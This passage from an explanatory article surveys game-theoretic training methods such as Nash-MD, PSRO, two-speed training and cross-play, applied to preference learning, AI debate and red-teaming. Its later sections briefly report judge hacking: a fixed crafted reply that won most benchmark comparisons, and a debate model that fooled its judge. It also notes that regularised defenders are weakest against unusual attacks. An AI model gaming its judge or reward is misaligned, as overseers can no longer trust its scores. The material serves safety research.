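Alternatively, once play has settled, the developer can make the result the new reference and start again. In matching pennies with τ = 0.1, each replacement cuts the remaining distance from the true equilibrium to about a tenth of what it was. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the board game Stratego this way, using regularised Nash dynamics. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) groups this method with magnetic mirror descent.

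Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program that did well in a tournament with people, is designed to stay close to a model of human play. This helps it learn strategies that suit human opponents and temporary allies, but nobody has proved that it leads to a Nash equilibrium in a game with seven players.

### The same pull in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, usually includes a pull of this kind. The model π maximises

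average reward − τ KL(π, ρ),

where ρ is the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π, ρ) is the average of ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the replies y that π writes. It is zero if the two models are identical, and grows as π favours replies that ρ rarely writes. The best possible model chooses each reply with probability proportional to ρ(y) e^(r(y)/τ), where r(y) is the reply's reward. If the reward is the chance of beating an opponent, this is exactly a best reply in a regularised game.

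Under the formula, with rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, training can multiply the odds of one reply over another by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model is a billion times less likely to write a decisive refutation than its usual reply, this bias will keep the refutation rare even if it wins every debate.

The pull also weakens the security guarantee. In a symmetric contest, a regularised equilibrium strategy π* beats an opponent π′ with probability at least

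1/2 + τ KL(π*, ρ) − τ KL(π′, ρ).

During training, opponents are penalized for straying from the reference model, but a real attacker faces no such penalty. Suppose τ = 0.1, π* has stayed close to the reference model, and the opponent always gives the same reply. The guarantee then disappears if the reference model would write that reply less than about 0.7% of the time, and most replies longer than a few words are far less likely than that. A red-teaming defender trained with this penalty is therefore least protected against attacks the reference model would rarely write.

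### Self-play on human preferences

The most direct attempts to apply convergence theorems to language models concern human preferences. Developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of replies and fit a reward model, which gives each reply a single score. Like an Elo rating, a single score can't represent a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three replies in the order A, B, C; another third in the order B, C, A; and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

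Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes two replies and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Two copies of the language model each write a reply, and each copy's payoff is the predicted probability that a person prefers its reply. The payoffs always add up to 1, so this is a two-player constant-sum game. An equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time against any other strategy, as judged by the preference model. In the example, the equilibrium strategy chooses each reply a third of the time. If one group of people were slightly larger, a reward model would favour a single reply, while the equilibrium would barely change.

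Their algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the model compete against a blend of itself and the reference. Each update has two steps:

1. Form a blend b with b(y) proportional to π(y)^(1−hτ) ρ(y)^(hτ).
2. Set the new π(y) proportional to b(y) e^(h w(y)), where w(y) is the probability that reply y beats a reply drawn from b.

If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the KL divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the last iterate is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates. With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates. The theorem assumes exact win probabilities and a separately adjustable number for every possible reply, neither of which is realistic for a language model.

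Munos and colleagues also tested approximate versions of the algorithm on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. They trained one model against a blend of itself and a small share of the reference model. The judge preferred this model to one trained by plain self-play 59% of the time, and to one trained only against the reference model 84% of the time. They used the same settings for all these methods and did not tune them separately.

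Later methods converge faster or need weaker assumptions.

| Method | What converges | Equilibrium reached | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD (2023) | Last iterate, with error proportional to 1/T | Regularised | A separate number for every reply |
| Direct Nash Optimization (2024) | Average of all iterates | Original | Exact updates |
| EGPO (2025) | Last iterate, exponentially fast | Regularised, or more slowly the original | A separate number for every reply |
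| Optimistic multiplicative weights (2025) | Last iterate, exponentially fast after an initial period | Original | Some equilibrium uses every reply |
| Proximal self-play (2025) | Last iterate | Regularised | Regularity conditions on the network |

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies the trial-step idea to preferences. Its analysis also allows for noisy estimates of the win probabilities. Noise doesn't slow convergence, but it leaves a final error proportional to 1/τ², so halving the pull τ quadruples this error.

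Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, avoid regularisation bias, but they assume an equilibrium that uses every possible reply, which doesn't suit language. Players use only best replies in equilibrium, so every reply, including random strings of characters, would have to win exactly half the time against that equilibrium.

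*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering real networks. It proves that plain self-play converges if the pull towards the reference is strong enough relative to how sharply the model's behaviour responds to its weights. Below that strength, training may be unstable. Adding a second pull, towards a recent version of the model, removes the need for that minimum strength. The proof still requires other conditions, including that the gradient is small only near a best reply. These conditions hold for some simple classes of model, but nobody has shown that they hold for a language model.

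In practice, their method, Nash Prox, uses a slowly updated average of past weights as the recent version. In an artificial preference game, Nash Prox got closer to equilibrium than the other methods. EGPO's trial steps weren't enough to keep a neural network stable. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model. A separate judge preferred replies from the model trained with Nash Prox to those from plain self-play 56% of the time. The researchers left EGPO and Nash-MD out of this comparison because the available code would have needed about 1,000 GPU-hours per setting.

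A win rate against another method's model doesn't measure distance from equilibrium, which depends on the worst case over all opponents. The language-model experiments therefore show that these methods can improve models, but not that the methods converged.

The gap between theory and practice is wider still for Direct Nash Optimization. Its theorem covers a random mixture of all the models from the run, but the practical version keeps only one. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and acknowledged that it doesn't inherit the guarantee. After three rounds, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 32% to 45%. In separate tests, the score fell by 6 to 10 points when they left out a stronger "teacher" model's replies, so the gains didn't come from self-play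 alone. The main experiments were single runs in which GPT-4o was both teacher and judge.

Another practical difficulty is that developers learn the payoffs only by paying for comparisons, so a method must also choose which replies to compare (*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, 2026). Researchers have also extended the approach to more than two players (*Towards General Preference Alignment*, 2026), but the two-player security guarantee does not automatically apply there.

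None of these methods corrects a faulty judge. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which a program won 86.5% of comparisons on the benchmark they used by always giving the same specially written reply. If a preference model has such a weakness, its equilibrium strategy must win at least half the time against that reply, probably by using the same trick. Judge hacking also occurred in Google DeepMind's experiment with pairs of solutions, where the payoffs were those of a preference game. A better algorithm might have reached the same bad strategy more reliably.

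### Training against a population

Population methods address a different problem, which is that a learner may face too few kinds of opponent. Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed the best-known general version in 2017, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It starts with a few strategies and repeats these steps:

1. Play every strategy against every other and record the payoffs in a table.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the table.
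3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against the equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock first adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the population adds scissors next. With all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new strategy gains anything against that mixture, so the process stops.

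In a finite two-player zero-sum game, this procedure always ends at an equilibrium if every new strategy is an exact best reply. In each round, either no improvement is found and the procedure stops, or it adds a pure strategy that the population lacked, and there are only finitely many pure strategies. In the worst case it must add all of them, which is infeasible in Go, where a single cycle can contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In general-sum games, even finding an equilibrium of the payoff table can be hard, and the table may have several equilibria.

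This method takes a lot of compute because each new member requires a training run. A population of 100 also has 4,950 pairings, and the developer has to store and sample from the resulting mixture of networks.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, in a league of agents with three roles. The main agents trained against themselves and the rest of the league. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their current weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The league kept frozen copies of all three types, which made the main agents less likely to forget how to beat old opponents. No theorem guarantees that such a league reaches an equilibrium.

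Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, shows why a good result against a population can mislead. In a tiny poker game, Kujur removed the first player's option to bet, so that player could only check and then fold to any bet. The player lost 0.93 per hand under ordinary self-play and 0.42 under PSRO with five strategies. Kujur describes the smaller loss as partial mitigation, but the player had no decisions left, so it can't have become safer. An opponent who always bets wins 1 per hand in either case, and the PSRO population was just worse at exploiting the player.

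In language-model training, GPT-Red and DACE use simple forms of this remedy. GPT-Red has many defenders, and DACE's defender practises on old attacks. Both widen the range of opponents, but neither can guarantee that no useful opponent is missing.

### Letting one player learn faster

Another approach trains the players at different speeds. The fast player, or follower, trains long enough to find a good reply to the slow player's current strategy. The slow player, or leader, then takes one step.

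Suppose Even leads in matching pennies and Odd replies perfectly. Whenever x is above zero, Odd sets y to −1, and Even responds by lowering x by h. Whenever x is below zero, Odd sets y to 1, and Even raises x by h. Even therefore moves to within h of a fair coin and stays there. But Odd always ends up with a completely predictable strategy, so this method makes only the leader safe.

The same argument works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. When the follower replies perfectly, the leader maximises its worst-case payoff, which is the minimum of several linear functions of the leader's probabilities. This function has no false peaks, so gradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate reach the maxmin strategy. Both parts of the argument fail for neural networks, because the follower finds only an approximate reply and the leader's objective may have many peaks. In the GAN experiments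 by Daskalakis and colleagues, training one network several times for each update to the other narrowed the cycle but didn't remove it.

In general-sum games, the target is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which can help with equilibrium selection. In the stag hunt, if the leader commits to stag, the follower hunts stag too, and both earn 4. But if the leader learns by gradient steps and starts out hunting stag 50% of the time, the follower hunts hare, so each step makes the leader less likely to hunt stag. The leader therefore never reaches the 75% threshold above which the follower would switch to stag.

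A released language model is a leader, since its weights stay fixed while attackers look for a reply. That is a good reason to train the attacker more than the defender in red-teaming. Microsoft's AdvGRPO does this by first training the attacker alone. Prover-estimator debate also has a leader, the prover, but its theorem relies on an estimator that nobody knows how to train. In preference learning, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the symmetric contest with a sequential one.

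### Aiming for correlated play

If reaching a Nash equilibrium is too hard in a general-sum game, a developer can aim for a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. Low regret is enough for a coarse correlated equilibrium, but a correlated equilibrium is stronger and requires low internal or swap regret.

Even a standard algorithm can achieve constant regret. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves it for Optimistic Hedge, which multiplies each action's probability by

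e^(−h(2 × latest loss − previous loss))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any number of players and actions, there is a step size small enough to keep every player's total regret below a fixed limit, however long they play. But the proof doesn't reveal how small the step has to be or how high the limit is, whereas Soleymani and Piliouras give explicit values for their own update rule. Like theirs, Ha's result assumes feedback on every action, which a language model doesn't get.

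To use a correlated equilibrium, the developer also has to preserve the correlation between players' strategies, for example by picking a random moment in training and deploying every player's strategy from that moment. This could work for a team of agents that one developer controls, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who won't follow the developer's random choice.

Some algorithms coordinate with copies of themselves and respond safely to other players. In CMLeS, which DiGiovanni and Zell describe, copies identify each other by playing an agreed sequence of actions and then look for an equilibrium. If the other players aren't copies, CMLeS adapts to them, and it switches to its maxmin strategy if its rewards fall too low. Over a long enough game, it averages nearly its maxmin payoff against any opponent. That guarantee suits repeated games with modest stakes, but in red-teaming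 a single early loss may do serious harm that a good average doesn't undo.

### Training a fresh opponent

A developer can also test the finished strategy directly, without a convergence theorem, by freezing it and training a new opponent to beat it, as the researchers did with KataGo. In a two-player zero-sum game, the result is a lower bound on exploitability whatever the training method, but a better opponent might exploit the strategy more. Even on 3×3 boards, Sokota and colleagues could only approximate their networks' exploitability.

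A failed search for an exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists. A training run starts from one point, explores a limited range of behaviour and gets no useful signal until it begins to win. If the researchers who attacked KataGo had trained against the full-strength version from the start, instead of beginning with weak versions, KataGo would have looked unbeatable.

Repeated searches can all miss an exploit that exists. If each independent run has a 5% chance of finding it, twenty runs will all miss it 36% of the time. In practice nobody knows the real chance, and it could be zero if every run shares the same blind spot. Running more trials with the same attacker doesn't solve this. If an attacker fails all 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3%, but we learn nothing about other attackers.

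A search can still be informative if the developer knows how powerful it is. The developer can estimate this by planting a weakness in a copy of the model and measuring how often the search finds it, though the result applies only to weaknesses similar to the planted one. Developers should also vary the search's starting points and report how much compute it used, since "no exploit found with 10% of the defender's training compute" is a clearer claim than "no exploit found".

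In debate, a fresh critic can win by pointing out errors in the solver's answers or by fooling the judge. In the second case the judge is unreliable, and the answers may be fine. Only questions with known answers, or a more reliable judge, can show which happened.

### Cross-play between distant opponents

Cross-play takes less compute because it uses models the developer has already trained. Pairing models trained with different random seeds reveals incompatible conventions, and pairing checkpoints from far apart in the same training run reveals forgetting and cycles.

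Pairings between distant checkpoints matter because slow changes between neighbouring checkpoints are hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 debates per pairing, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a drift of one point per interval. Developers should still test intermediate checkpoints, because two checkpoints a full cycle apart would look alike. With 20 saved versions of each player, a complete table has 400 pairings.

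In a zero-sum game, such a table also gives a lower bound on exploitability with no extra work. If the final defender's worst result against any saved attacker is 15 points below the value of the game, its exploitability is at least 15 points, apart from sampling error. The absence of bad results is much weaker evidence that exploitability is low, as KataGo's record against its past attackers showed.

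The last table compares the remedies and their use so far.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Proven result | Use in debate | Use in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic or extragradient updates | Cycling | The last iterate converges in zero-sum games with payoffs linear in each player's choice | None known | None known |
| Pull towards a reference | Cycling, drift from human behaviour | The last iterate converges to a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games | Possible with a KL penalty, but without a proof for networks | Possible with a KL penalty, but weakest against unusual attacks |
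| Preference-based self-play | Cyclic preferences | The last iterate converges in two-player preference games, under strong assumptions about the model | DeepMind's judge compared two solutions, and the model hacked it | None known |
| Populations | Forgetting, too few kinds of opponent | PSRO reaches equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games if best replies are exact | Irving and colleagues suggested a pool of old opponents | GPT-Red's many defenders, DACE's store of old attacks |
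| Two-speed training | Cycling, weak opponents | The slow player approaches its maxmin strategy in finite two-player zero-sum games if the fast one replies perfectly | Theory of prover-estimator debate | AdvGRPO trains the attacker first |
| Correlated targets | No convergence to Nash equilibrium | Average joint play converges in every finite game, without security against strangers | Theory for idealised debaters | None known |
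| Fresh opponent | Undiscovered exploits | A lower bound on exploitability in two-player zero-sum games | None known for a debater trained by self-play | Outside attack programs tested DACE's defenders |
| Cross-play | Cycles, forgetting, incompatible conventions | No guarantee beyond the opponents tested | DeepMind paired checkpoints 5% of a run apart | DACE and GPT-Red paired players from many stages |
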